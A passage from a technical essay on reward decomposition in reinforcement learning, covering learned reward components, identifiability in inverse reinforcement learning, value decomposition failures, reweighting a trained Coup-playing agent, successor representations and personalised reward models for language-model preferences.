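The network can distinguish the last two rows even though the total is zero in both, which Grimm and Singh's shares cannot do. Its components would also work well with the new weights. However, the errors in the two components have opposite signs in every row, as expected when training checks only their sum.

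The minimal-feature rule also does not guarantee such a good result. Both components already use the agent's position, so adding any function of that position to one and subtracting it from the other leaves their features unchanged. The balcony bonus is one such function. The network seems to have avoided large errors of this kind in the treasure game, but the rule does not explain why.

Lin and colleagues also tried RD2 on Atari games. In UpNDown, the player earns 2 points for jumping on a car and 3 for hitting a flag. In two examples of a jump, the car component received 1.68 and 1.98 of the 2 points, and in two examples of a flag, the flag component received 2.85 and 2.78 of the 3. The rewards in Gopher, 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher, separated less cleanly.

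| Event in Gopher | Hole component | Gopher component |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a hole, two examples | 0.12 and 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Catching a gopher, two examples | 0.21 and 0.24 | 0.61 and 0.59 |

More than a quarter of the reward for a gopher went to the component meant for holes. That component gives about twice as much reward for a gopher as for a hole. If designers dropped the gopher component to make the agent leave gophers alone, catching one would still be the agent's best action.

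When Lin and colleagues trained agents with RD2 on the original games, the agents learned slowly at first, while the components were still inaccurate, but then learned faster than both Rainbow and the 2019 distributional method. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, called RD2 "dynamics-blind" because it ignores how the environment moves from state to state. This helps with reuse because the components do not depend on any policy, but it also means RD2 may separate two rewards that no agent could ever collect separately.

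Another reviewer asked whether the extra components would stay empty if there were more components than sources of reward. The definition rules this out, because it doesn't allow one component's set of features to be contained in another's, and an empty set is contained in every other set. The method would therefore have to split a single source of reward between components.

Whether the corner grid's reward can be decomposed depends on the assumption a method makes. The grid's only features are the agent's row and column, so RD2's rule would require one component that depends only on the row and another that depends only on the column. For any such pair, the total rewards at the top-left corner and the centre must add up to the same number as those at the middle of the top edge and the middle of the left edge. Here the first sum is 1 and the second is 0, so no decomposition satisfies the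 rule. Grimm and Singh's method easily separates the four corners.

### Two ways to divide Seaquest

In Seaquest, Grimm and Singh's components mostly correspond to regions of the screen, while one of the two components in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* corresponds to divers and oxygen and the other to sharks. Consistent with this division, the diver component tends to favour going up, and the shark component tends to favour going down and firing. When the shark component alone determined the actions, the submarine soon ran out of oxygen.

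Regional components suit a change such as rewarding the agent only on the left side of the screen, if the boundary falls between regions, but they would not suit a change in the points for divers. Suppose the left and right halves of the screen each yield 30 points from sharks and 20 from divers, and the designers double the points for divers, which raises the total from 100 to 140. Weights of 1.4 on both halves give the same total, but they raise the reward for sharks as much as for divers, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. With separate diver and shark components, a weight of 2 on the diver component would be right or nearly right, since each component also contains a little of the other's reward.

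The two divisions may overlap in places, because the agent receives the reward for divers at the surface and most sharks are below it. A new reward that counted sharks only when they were on the left would require combining both divisions.

Neither of the papers on learned decompositions that followed Grimm and Singh's tested its components on a modified reward. Both focus on learning the original game, which shapes their criticisms of earlier work. The 2019 paper criticises Grimm and Singh for not using their decomposition to learn better policies. This is fair for Seaquest and Assault, where agents restricted to the old policies did worse than an ordinary DQN on the original games, but in Pacman an agent with three old policies did slightly better. The 2019 paper also criticises an earlier system, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, for needing a person to divide the state in advance.

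More importantly for reuse, the RD2 paper objects that the distributional method works out component rewards from the returns of its own policy. The method therefore cannot supply them for arbitrary states and actions, and a new agent would have trouble training on them. RD2 can supply them for any state and action, so it is better suited to a test on modified rewards, although nobody has yet reported one.

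### What behaviour leaves open

In the cases so far, the total reward was known and only its division into components was uncertain. In inverse reinforcement learning, the total is also unknown. A program observes another agent, usually called the expert, and infers what reward would explain the expert's behaviour.

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much one expert's behaviour reveals. They assume that the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus, of strength λ, for varying its actions, so that it takes every action sometimes and good ones more often. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, then for any function v of the state, the reward

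R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

explains the behaviour perfectly, and v is the expert's value function under that reward. An observer can therefore choose one number freely for each state. On a grid with 25 squares and four moves, a reward that can depend on both has 100 numbers, of which the policy settles 75.

Two rewards that explain the same policy differ by a shaping term averaged over the next state. The policy therefore determines the total reward up to such a term, which is the same kind of difference that was harmless between components.

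Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this to other kinds of data. An expert that only ever takes the best actions reveals less than one that sometimes errs, because any reward with the same best actions fits equally well. Comparisons can reveal more. Suppose people choose between two stretches of behaviour with returns G₁ and G₂, and prefer the second with probability

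exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)],

where β measures how reliable they are. With β = 1, they pick the better stretch 73% of the time if it is ahead by 1 point and 88% of the time if it is ahead by 2. Their mistakes therefore show how large the difference is, which perfect judges would never reveal. If people can compare stretches of any length, including a single move with no move at all, the answers determine the reward of every possible move. If they compare only complete runs from the start, some shaping remains open. These results assume unlimited data and people whose errors follow the formula exactly.

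Whether such ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment they came from. But even complete knowledge of the total reward would not be enough for reweighting its components. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity inherits its ambiguity. By the same reasoning, as long as the weights stay equal, behaviour and comparisons depend on the components only through their sum, so no amount of either can distinguish r₁ and r₂ from r₁ + f and r₂ − f. To tell these apart, people would have to judge the coffee and the food separately.

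### More environments, same reward

Data from other environments can determine the total reward. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their discount factors or dynamics differ enough. Suppose the total reward in the balcony example, and not just one component, includes the bonus of 2.7 and the exit charge of 3. These cancel for an expert with γ = 0.9, so they don't affect its behaviour. An expert with γ = 0.5 discounts the charge to 1.5 and gains 1.2 from the detour, so it will go over the balcony more often.

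*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy way to check whether two experts' policies determine the reward. Each expert has an unknown value function, so with N states there are 2N unknown numbers. Comparing the two policies gives a set of linear equations in these unknowns, and the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank of the equations (the number that are independent) is 2N − 1. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35.

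In some environments, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward. If part of the state changes on its own, such as the weather, then a reward for sunny days doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues found this problem in a model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity. The model had 400 states, and the rank was 552 when it needed to be 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the data determined it exactly.

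An observer may not need to know the reward completely to train an optimal agent in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward consistent with the behaviour of two experts will train an optimal agent in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a windy grid world, observing four experts, each under a different wind, was enough to train optimal agents for other winds, although the reward was still uncertain.

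All of these results concern changed dynamics. They do not help divide the total into components, because f cancels in the total for any wind or discount factor.

### "Disentangled" rewards

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also splits a reward into parts, for a different purpose. It trains one network to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's, and trains the learner to make them harder to distinguish. The network's estimate has the form

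g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so it consists of a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term. The aim is for h to absorb the shaping and leave the true reward in g.

Researchers in this field call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the right policies when the environment's dynamics change, whereas Grimm and Singh use the word for reward components that an agent can obtain separately. A reward can fully meet the first definition without providing the information needed to double the weight of one component, such as the reward for getting coffee.

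The split works only if the true reward depends on the state alone and the environment meets a further condition. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues show that all the states must be linked, either directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are linked directly if the agent can reach both from the same state in a single step. A chessboard doesn't meet this condition if the agent must move to an adjacent square every step, because it can reach only black squares from a white one and only white squares from a black one. A bonus for white squares then makes no difference to the agent's choices, because it will be on white every other step whatever it does.

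Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rank condition for environments with random transitions and give a three-state example that satisfies the original linking condition but fails theirs. They also argue that soft actor-critic imitates the expert well, but that its bonus for varied actions gets mixed into the estimated reward, which makes that reward depend on the old dynamics. They therefore recommend learning the reward with a different algorithm and using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy.

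### Several rewards, unknown weights

Unlike new dynamics, a second reward in the same environment can determine the components. If designers know that coffee now counts double and food is unchanged, they can subtract the old total from the new one to get the coffee component. f must now be zero, because otherwise (w₁ − w₂)f would appear in the new total.

Often the weights are unknown too. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study an expert whose reward changes over time, such as an animal that explores, gets thirsty, heads for water and then goes home. They assume the reward at every moment is a weighted sum of the same few features, but do not specify which features or how many. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at successive moments therefore has low rank, and they search for a low-rank matrix consistent with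 the expert's behaviour.

In a 5x5 grid with a home square and a water square, they recovered both features accurately over 50 time steps, but they had to use the true features to align the results. They note that infinitely many sets of features fit the same matrix. Coffee and food, for example, span the same rewards as their sum and difference. The low-rank assumption can be used to find the span, but not to tell which features in it people would recognise as home and water.

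Shehab and colleagues also tested the assumption that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm found all five changes in the reward when given the expert's exact policy. When given samples of the expert's behaviour instead, it needed eight million trajectories to find all five, and with 200,000 it found only about one on average.

To test whether the learned rewards transfer, they added either walls or squares where the agent tends to get stuck to the grid. In the grid with walls, they measured how well each policy predicted an optimal agent's behaviour, using average log-likelihood (higher is better). A policy trained on their recovered reward scored −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward and −1.285 for keeping the old policy. Two earlier methods scored −1.324 and −1.355. The weights followed the same course as before, so this again tests only new dynamics. They did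 not try the recovered features on a new mixture of home and water, although their span should be enough to express one.

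## Whether component values and policies survive a change of reward

An agent with the right reward components can still behave badly, because it chooses actions by their values, and an action's value depends on what the agent will do afterwards.

In a simple example, an agent starts in a hall, where it can enter a room with coffee or step into a corridor. From the corridor it can enter a room with food or return to the hall. Coffee is worth 10 points and food 8, entering either room ends the trip, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to take the coffee at once. Even from the corridor, going back for coffee is worth 9 points, one more than the food.

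### When separate values add up to too much

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents built from several learners, each of which estimates the value of every available action for its own reward. A central arbitrator adds up these estimates and picks the action with the highest total.

Whether the totals are right depends on how the learners update their estimates. In ordinary Q-learning, learner i uses the rule

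Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)].

Learner i takes the maximum over its own values, so Qᵢ becomes the most of component i that the agent could collect if it maximised only that component. The table shows the result in the building.

| Move | Coffee value | Food value | Sum | Best total the agent can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to coffee | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hall to corridor | 8.1 | 7.2 | 15.3 | 8.1 |
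| Corridor to food | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Corridor to hall | 9 | 6.48 | 15.48 | 9 |

The agent prefers the corridor when it is in the hall and the hall when it is in the corridor, so it walks back and forth forever and collects nothing. Each value is correct for an agent with a single goal, but the sum counts both the coffee and the food, and the agent can have only one. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* credits Laroche and colleagues with a later formal analysis of this failure, which they named the attractor phenomenon.

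The error always goes in the same direction. The best total for one policy can never exceed the sum of the best totals for separate policies:

max over π of [Q₁(s, a, π) + Q₂(s, a, π)] ≤ max over π of Q₁(s, a, π) + max over π of Q₂(s, a, π).

Russell and Zimdars solve the problem with Sarsa, an algorithm that replaces the maximum with the value of the action a′ that the agent takes next. All the learners then base their values on the same future actions, and the agent as a whole learns the best policy. Suppose the agent in the building switches to such an update, always takes the action with the highest sum, and updates both corridor moves in each round with α = 1. After five rounds, the sum for entering the corridor has fallen from 15.3 to 9.1, and the agent takes the coffee instead. After seven rounds, all the values are exact.

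### The same error in a deep network

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used one value function per component to make learning easier. A single component usually depends on only part of the state, so a network can represent its value more simply. Their system, HRA, scored above human level on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives HRA's update, which uses each component's own best next action, as the faulty learners in the building do. This probably does little harm in Ms. Pac-Man because eating one pellet usually leaves the others to eat later.

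*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world in which HRA failed. The grid contains cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15. Reaching the treasure ends the game, but collecting gold does not. Directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its gold component predicted that the agent could still collect the gold after hitting the wall, but not after taking the treasure. In the paper's Lunar Lander test, HRA's policy kept getting worse, while agents trained with two other update rules learned to land consistently.

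One of those updates was a version of Sarsa. Its component values are harder to interpret because they reflect the effects of the random moves the agent makes to explore. If the agent in the building takes its second choice 10% of the time, Sarsa gives a step into the corridor a food value of 0.78, although the agent would never eat if it stopped exploring.

Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore prefer a second update. It first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state, then uses that action for every component:

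Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺)].

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action, each component converges to its correct value under the best overall policy. The usual proof for Q-learning covers only the total value and does not extend directly to the components, but they show that a similar argument works after a finite number of updates. The RD2 agents that Lin and colleagues trained on Atari use the same kind of update.

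*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* also updates every component from the jointly chosen action, but its conclusion that the separate values have no meaning until they are added together is too strong, at least for the plain version of the update. With that version, a designer can still read a component's value as the amount of that component the agent will collect under its overall policy, though no longer as the most it could collect.

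### What happens when the weights change

If the designers double the weight on food, to 16 points, the best policy from the hall becomes going through the corridor to the food. That policy is worth 0.9 × 16 = 14.4.

An agent that learned with the corrected update has exact values for its old policy. Under that policy, an agent in the corridor turns back for coffee, so entering the corridor has a coffee value of 8.1 and a food value of zero. Doubling the weight on food, or raising it by any amount, leaves the food value at zero, so the agent stays in the hall and keeps taking the coffee.

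Other ways of calculating the component values lead to different behaviour. The table includes "mean bootstrapping", which *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* attributes to HRA. This method averages the values of the next actions instead of taking their maximum, so the resulting values are those of an agent that moves at random.

| Source of the component values | Rating of coffee from the hall | Rating of the corridor from the hall | Behaviour | Points earned |
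|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old best policy | 10 | 8.1 | Takes the coffee | 10 |
| Each component's own best policy, added together | 10 | 22.5 | Walks back and forth | 0 |
| Random policy | 10 | 11.6 | Takes the food | 14.4 |
| Better of a coffee policy and a food policy | 10 | 14.4 | Takes the food | 14.4 |

The last row shows generalised policy improvement, which evaluates each stored policy on both components before comparing the policies. It uses the same two policies as the second row, but it never adds together rewards expected under different policies. The random policy also does well here because it sometimes reaches the food, so its values reflect where the food is. In a large building, a random agent would rarely reach the food, and its values would reflect the location only weakly.

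The first row is disappointing, but if the values are exact, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well under the new reward as it would by following the old policy. This is because choosing actions by the old policy's reweighted values is generalised policy improvement with a single stored policy. The second row has no such guarantee, because its sums are not the values of any single policy.

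Further learning can close the gap, but only if the agent still explores, because otherwise it never enters the corridor. Once there, it will take the food, which is worth 16 points, rather than go back, which is worth 9. The next update then raises the corridor's rating from 8.1 to 14.4 (with α = 1).

### Reweighting a trained bluffer

Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, tested what happens when designers change a component's weight after training and the agent cannot learn further. Their agents played Coup, a card game in which players hold hidden cards and may claim to have cards they lack. An opponent can challenge a claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card.

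The reward's four components were 10 points for winning and 1 point each for a successful lie, a successful challenge and tricking an opponent into a mistaken challenge. Keane and colleagues trained an agent with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on the other three. The agent still learned values for those three components, but the values did not affect its choices. Despite its name, the method reweights components rather than masking them, since each component has the same weight in every state.

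The researchers then set the weight on lying to various values between −5 and 5 and had the agent play 5,000 games at each. With negative weights, the agent almost never lied, and its win rate barely changed. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies. The win rate fell steadily as the weight rose. The pattern was similar against harder opponents.

Keane and colleagues suggest that lying is advantageous in only a few situations, so an honest agent has to change only a few decisions, while an agent that seeks out lies has to take more and more risks. The component values may also contribute, because they describe an agent that tells one lie and then goes back to playing only to win. They therefore understate the risk of each lie, since the agent will lie again on its next turn.

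After the reweighting, the agent may have scored better on its new reward than before, even though it won less often. Winning is worth 10 points, so a drop of ten percentage points in the win rate lowers the average score by 1 point per game, and one extra successful lie per game makes up for it.

Two features of the test made success easier. First, the reward for a lie arrives as soon as the lie succeeds, so the agent can learn to avoid lying without accurately predicting its later behaviour. Reaching the food in the building is harder because it takes two new decisions in a row. Second, the opponents' policies stayed fixed. Opponents who learned that the agent never lied could stop challenging it, and it would then no longer benefit from the cards they lose when a challenge fails.

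### What designers can read from the values

Designers who revise a reward can use component values to predict which changes will affect the agent's choices. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare two actions by subtracting their component values. In the corridor of the original building, going back beats taking the food by 9 points on coffee and loses by 8 on food, so the agent will change its choice once the weight on food rises above 9/8. In the hall, taking the coffee beats entering the corridor by 1.9 points on coffee and ties on food, so no weight on food will change the agent's choice.

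When a reward has many components, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the comparison by listing only the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If an action is ahead by 6, 3 and 1 on three components and behind by 7 on a fourth, the first two advantages are enough to explain the choice.

MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence on the agent in a given state as the distance between the best policy's action and the action the best policy would take if that component were missing. A component's influence can differ greatly from its value. A component may be worth many points but have almost no influence, because the agent will receive about the same amount whatever it does.

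In one run of a two-legged robot on an obstacle course, forward progress dominated the robot's decisions except when it was about to fall into a pit and when it could no longer move forward. In the second case, the penalty for falling took over, which showed that the robot's policy favoured standing still over falling. In Lunar Lander, the penalty for crashing influenced decisions strongly early in training and less later, while the bonus for landing had little influence at the start. A designer could use such measurements to decide which weight to change and when.

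Finding the best policy without each component would take a separate training run for each one. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore approximate influence from the current policy's values, by comparing small improvements to the policy with and without the component. The approximation is useful for understanding the agent's current behaviour, but it can miss the effect of a new weight. When food counts double in the building, the best policy's choice in the hall depends on whether the food component is included. With the old values, the agent would take the coffee with or without the food component in the sum, so comparing those two choices shows no influence from food.

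### Separate learners for separate needs

Some agents have to keep learning while their needs or surroundings change. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared an agent with one network for all its needs with an agent that had a separate network for each. Homeostasis means keeping bodily quantities, such as temperature or blood sugar, close to their proper levels.

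The grid world has four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. The agent has an internal level for each resource, which starts at 0.5 and has a target of 5. Standing near a resource raises its level, and all four levels drop by 0.004 at every step. The agent sees only the nine squares around it and its own levels. It has a single life of 30,000 steps and must learn during it.

Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The modular agent sums the values from its four networks and takes the action with the highest total. The single-network agent improved when it explored longer, but the modular agent matched or outperformed its best versions while exploring with random moves in only 1% of steps from the beginning. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network explores while another is in control. For example, a trip to find water also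 exposes the food network to a new part of the grid.

Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, far above anything the agents had seen. The network for that need stopped receiving reward, which is similar to removing a component. Over 50 runs, the modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single-network agent's levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

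The reward formulas probably account for part of this difference. Each agent's reward is the reduction in its "drive" from one step to the next. If dᵢ is the distance of level i from 5, the single-network agent's drive is

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

while the four networks of the modular agent have separate drives of d₁², d₂², d₃² and d₄². Suppose one level is 2 below its target and the agent raises it by 1 while the other levels are on target. Both agents earn 2² − 1² = 3 points. Once the fourth level is stuck 15 above its target, the same improvement still earns the modular agent 3 points, but the single-network agent earns only

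√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) = 0.033.

Its reward for looking after its remaining needs is 90 times smaller than before. The four separate rewards also do not add up to the single one, so the experiment compares two different rewards as well as two designs. Giving the single-network agent the sum of the four separate rewards would isolate the effect of the design.

The modular networks learned with the standard Q-learning loss, which uses each network's own best next action. Russell and Zimdars had shown that this leads to poor behaviour overall, yet it did well here, possibly because of the discount factor. Dulberg and colleagues used γ = 0.5, which worked best for the single-network agent, so rewards more than a few steps away hardly counted. With the same discount factor in the original building, the corridor's inflated sum is only 6.5, and the agent correctly takes the coffee.

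A fuller version of the work, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023), reports that modular agents were also robust in a range of changing environments and coped better as the number of needs grew. It attributes the robustness to their built-in exploration and more efficient representations. These results are good evidence that separate learners can help an agent keep learning after a change. But the researchers defined the needs themselves, so the experiments do not show whether components learned from a total reward would help in the same way.

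### Learning the environment without a reward

Another approach is to ignore rewards during the first stage of training and learn where each course of action leads. The simplest version is the successor representation, a table M in which M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ from state s under some policy. It consists of successor features with one feature for every state, so any reward that depends only on the state is in the span of these features, including the new point at the centre of the corner grid. But the table describes a single policy, so for an agent that always fetches coffee it contains no visits to the food room.

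Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, solve this by making the policy an input. A list of numbers z represents the task, and π_z is the agent's policy for that task. Let M(s, a, s′, π_z) be the expected discounted visits to s′ after action a in state s. Two networks, F and B, approximate it as

M(s, a, s′, π_z) ≈ ρ(s′) F(s, a, z) · B(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the proportion of the training data in state s′ and the dot is an inner product. When the agent receives a reward R, it calculates

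z = sum over all s′ of ρ(s′)R(s′)B(s′).

Multiplying the approximation by the reward and adding up over the states gives

Q(s, a, π_z) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z.

During training, π_z always takes the action that maximises this product, so if the approximation were exact, π_z would be the best policy for R. In the building, after a step into the corridor, the list z for the original reward would give 0.81 discounted coffee visits and no food visits, while the list for the new reward would give 0.9 food visits and no coffee visits. The predicted behaviour changes with the reward, so the agent would go straight to the food.

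Touati, Rapin and Ollivier compared forward-backward representations with several kinds of successor features in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022). The agents learned from existing recordings of simulated robots without the test rewards, and were "zero-shot" in that they got no further training when they received those rewards. Forward-backward representations did best overall, and with a good set of recordings they reached 85% of the performance of agents trained directly on the test rewards. Successor features did well when the features reflected how the environment's states connect, but several other kinds of features, including some learned by reconstructing or predicting states, gave inconsistent results.

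### Representations that change less with the policy

Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, try to build a table that stays useful when the policy changes by basing it on longer courses of action, called options. Someone fetching a different object from the next room takes different steps once inside, but still has to go through the same door. A table based on moves such as "go through the door" should therefore change less from one task to the next.

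Yu and Lengyel derive the options from the layout of the environment, without using the task's reward. They first calculate the successor representation of an agent that moves at random, then find its main eigenvectors, which are patterns over the states that reflect how the environment is connected. Each eigenvector v defines an option that rewards a move from s to s′ with v(s′) − v(s), so the option leads the agent towards a peak of v.

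The test used a grid of four connected rooms, where an agent learned to reach one goal 10 steps from the start and then had to reach a second goal 18 steps from the same start. Over 20 runs of each agent, the hierarchical table changed significantly less between the two goals than the ordinary one did. Agents that used it also learned the second goal significantly faster relative to the first.

The agents learned values for the second goal faster, but they still had to learn them, whereas forward-backward representations aim to avoid relearning. When an agent can explore the environment in advance, Yu and Lengyel recommend averaging the tables from the best policies for a range of practice tasks. This makes the result more stable, but it brings rewards back into training, and the average depends partly on which practice tasks the designers chose.

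They also compress the table into a few non-negative factors. Each factor covers a limited part of the environment, and together they line up with features such as doorways. These factors are easier to interpret than the eigenvectors, which spread over the whole grid. But the factors divide the environment by location, as Grimm and Singh's Atari components mostly did, and have the same trouble separating rewards found in the same place.

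### What an agent gives up by ignoring rewards

An agent that derives components from rewards can learn which differences between states have mattered so far. An agent that learns without rewards has to prepare for all such differences with limited capacity. If z contains 50 numbers, then in an environment with more than 50 states, some different rewards will produce the same z and therefore the same behaviour. The method also depends on its data. If the recordings never include the food room, ρ is zero there, and a reward for food has no effect on z.

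Designers do not have to choose between the two approaches. The formula for z is linear in the reward, so if coffee and food on their own give z₁ and z₂, the reward w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ gives

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂.

The agent can use this z to choose its policy, and F(s, a, z) · z₂ then estimates how much food it will collect. This would give the designers a policy for the new weights and a separate value for each component. They would still have to specify what counts as coffee and as food, because a representation learned without rewards doesn't mark that distinction as more important than any other.

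### Rewards that keep changing

In most of these experiments, researchers change the reward once, at a time they choose. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) set a harder standard in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, where an agent must learn throughout a single life with limited memory and computation, no resets, and no signal that its task has changed. They want such an agent to have ten abilities, including learning reusable skills before any reward makes them useful and revising its trade-offs as priorities change. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten.

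Barreto and colleagues tested 250 rewards in a row, but their agents received a signal when each new task began. Dulberg and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the standard in some respects, since their agents ran without interruption and received no signal when the reward changed. However, the reward changed only once, and the researchers supplied the components.

Repeated changes could also make old component values less reliable. Suppose the designers set the weight on food to zero for a long time and then restore it. Meanwhile, the agent has no reason to visit the food room. If it discards old experience to save memory, it has no data to correct its food values when training on other components alters the network they share. Keane and colleagues' agent did learn about lying while the weight on lying was zero, but lies still helped it win its game, so it kept gathering the experience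 it needed.

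## Whether reward features learned from some people fit others

A new person's preferences can be treated as a modified reward, because the prompts and possible answers stay the same and only the scores change. If people differ only in how much they care about a shared set of features, such as length or formality, each person's reward is a different weighting of those features. A developer who has already learned the features then needs only the new person's weights.

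Most reward models for language models do not account for these differences. Developers show people a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and ask which they prefer. They then train a network r to score answers so that the choices people made are as probable as possible. They usually assume that people choose by the same formula as in the earlier comparisons between stretches of behaviour (with β = 1), so that an answer wins more often the further ahead it scores. When the developers pool everyone's choices, r describes an average person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while varying the answer in the same proportions disappoints everyone about half the time.

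### Shared features and personal weights

Their reward-feature model applies the linear form behind successor features to people. Person h has the reward

r_h(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y),

where everyone shares the features φ and only the weights belong to h. Suppose one answer scores 2 for detail and −1 for humour, and another scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 rates the answers at 1.5 and 0.5, and picks the first 73% of the time. Someone who dislikes detail, with weights of −1 and 0.5, rates them at −2.5 and 0.5 and picks the first only 5% of the time.

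During training, each comparison is labelled with an anonymous number for the rater who made it. The network learns the features and every rater's weights together, and the raters never have to explain their choices. To fit a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights to their own comparisons. This is logistic regression on the differences φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), which is a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. If there are too many features during training, the network can learn a separate reward for each rater, and those rewards need not apply to anyone else.

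### More raters or more answers

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, each make n comparisons. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], with g = ln(2/δ).

The loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A is how much the loss varies, on average, between comparisons by the same person, and B is how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person reduce A's contribution but not B's. The table shows the results for A = 0.05, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

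| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.062 |
| 60 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.016 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.009 |

Asking the same 60 people unlimited questions hardly helps, but spreading the same 6,000 questions over more people helps a lot. The last row has too few comparisons per rater for the reward-feature model, which could hardly estimate a rater's weights from one comparison.

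Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, a similar method that describes each person as a mixture of K prototypes, prove a bound for newcomers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a simplified version of their model has an excess error of at most

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where D is the size of the network's representation of an answer, N is the number of people in the training data and m is now the number of comparisons each person makes, including the newcomer. The first term is the error in the shared part, and a newcomer cannot reduce it by answering more questions.

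A second bound from Barreto and colleagues covers the model that training selects, but it applies to new raters only if training also fits each person's weights afresh from a small sample before every prediction. In their experiments, they instead learned the raters' weights alongside the features, so the bound is better read as advice on collecting data than as a guarantee for those models. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use a training method closer to the one the bound requires. For each rater, their program starts from common weights, adjusts them on some of the rater's comparisons and tests them on the rest. It then uses the test errors to update both the common starting weights and the features, with extra emphasis on the raters whom the model fits worst. They report that this method adapts to new raters better than earlier ones.

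### Five hundred simulated newcomers

Barreto and colleagues tested the reward-feature model on simulated raters so that they would know what each rater wanted. They took about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and wrote 13 features that a program can compute exactly. These include an answer's length, its proportion of adverbs, its alliteration and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 8,192 possible raters. A rater always prefers the answer with the higher total, where liked features add to the total and disliked ones subtract from it.

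In the main setting, each person had a 70% chance of liking each of the 13 features. Sixty simulated raters supplied the training choices, and 500 others were the newcomers. The model, built on the small language model Gemma 1.1 2B, was not given these features and instead learned 32 from the choices. An ordinary reward model, trained without labels showing which rater made each choice, predicted 62.6% of the newcomers' choices.

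| Comparisons from each newcomer | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The personal model clearly outperforms the ordinary one with 10 comparisons but does worse with five or fewer. A developer would do better to start new users at the average and adjust from there as evidence comes in.

Accuracy rose with the number of training raters, as the bound suggests. When people disagreed more, the ordinary model got worse, while a reward-feature model with at least 32 features hardly changed. When the models chose among up to 40 answers written by other language models, the newcomers preferred the personal model's picks to the ordinary model's, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

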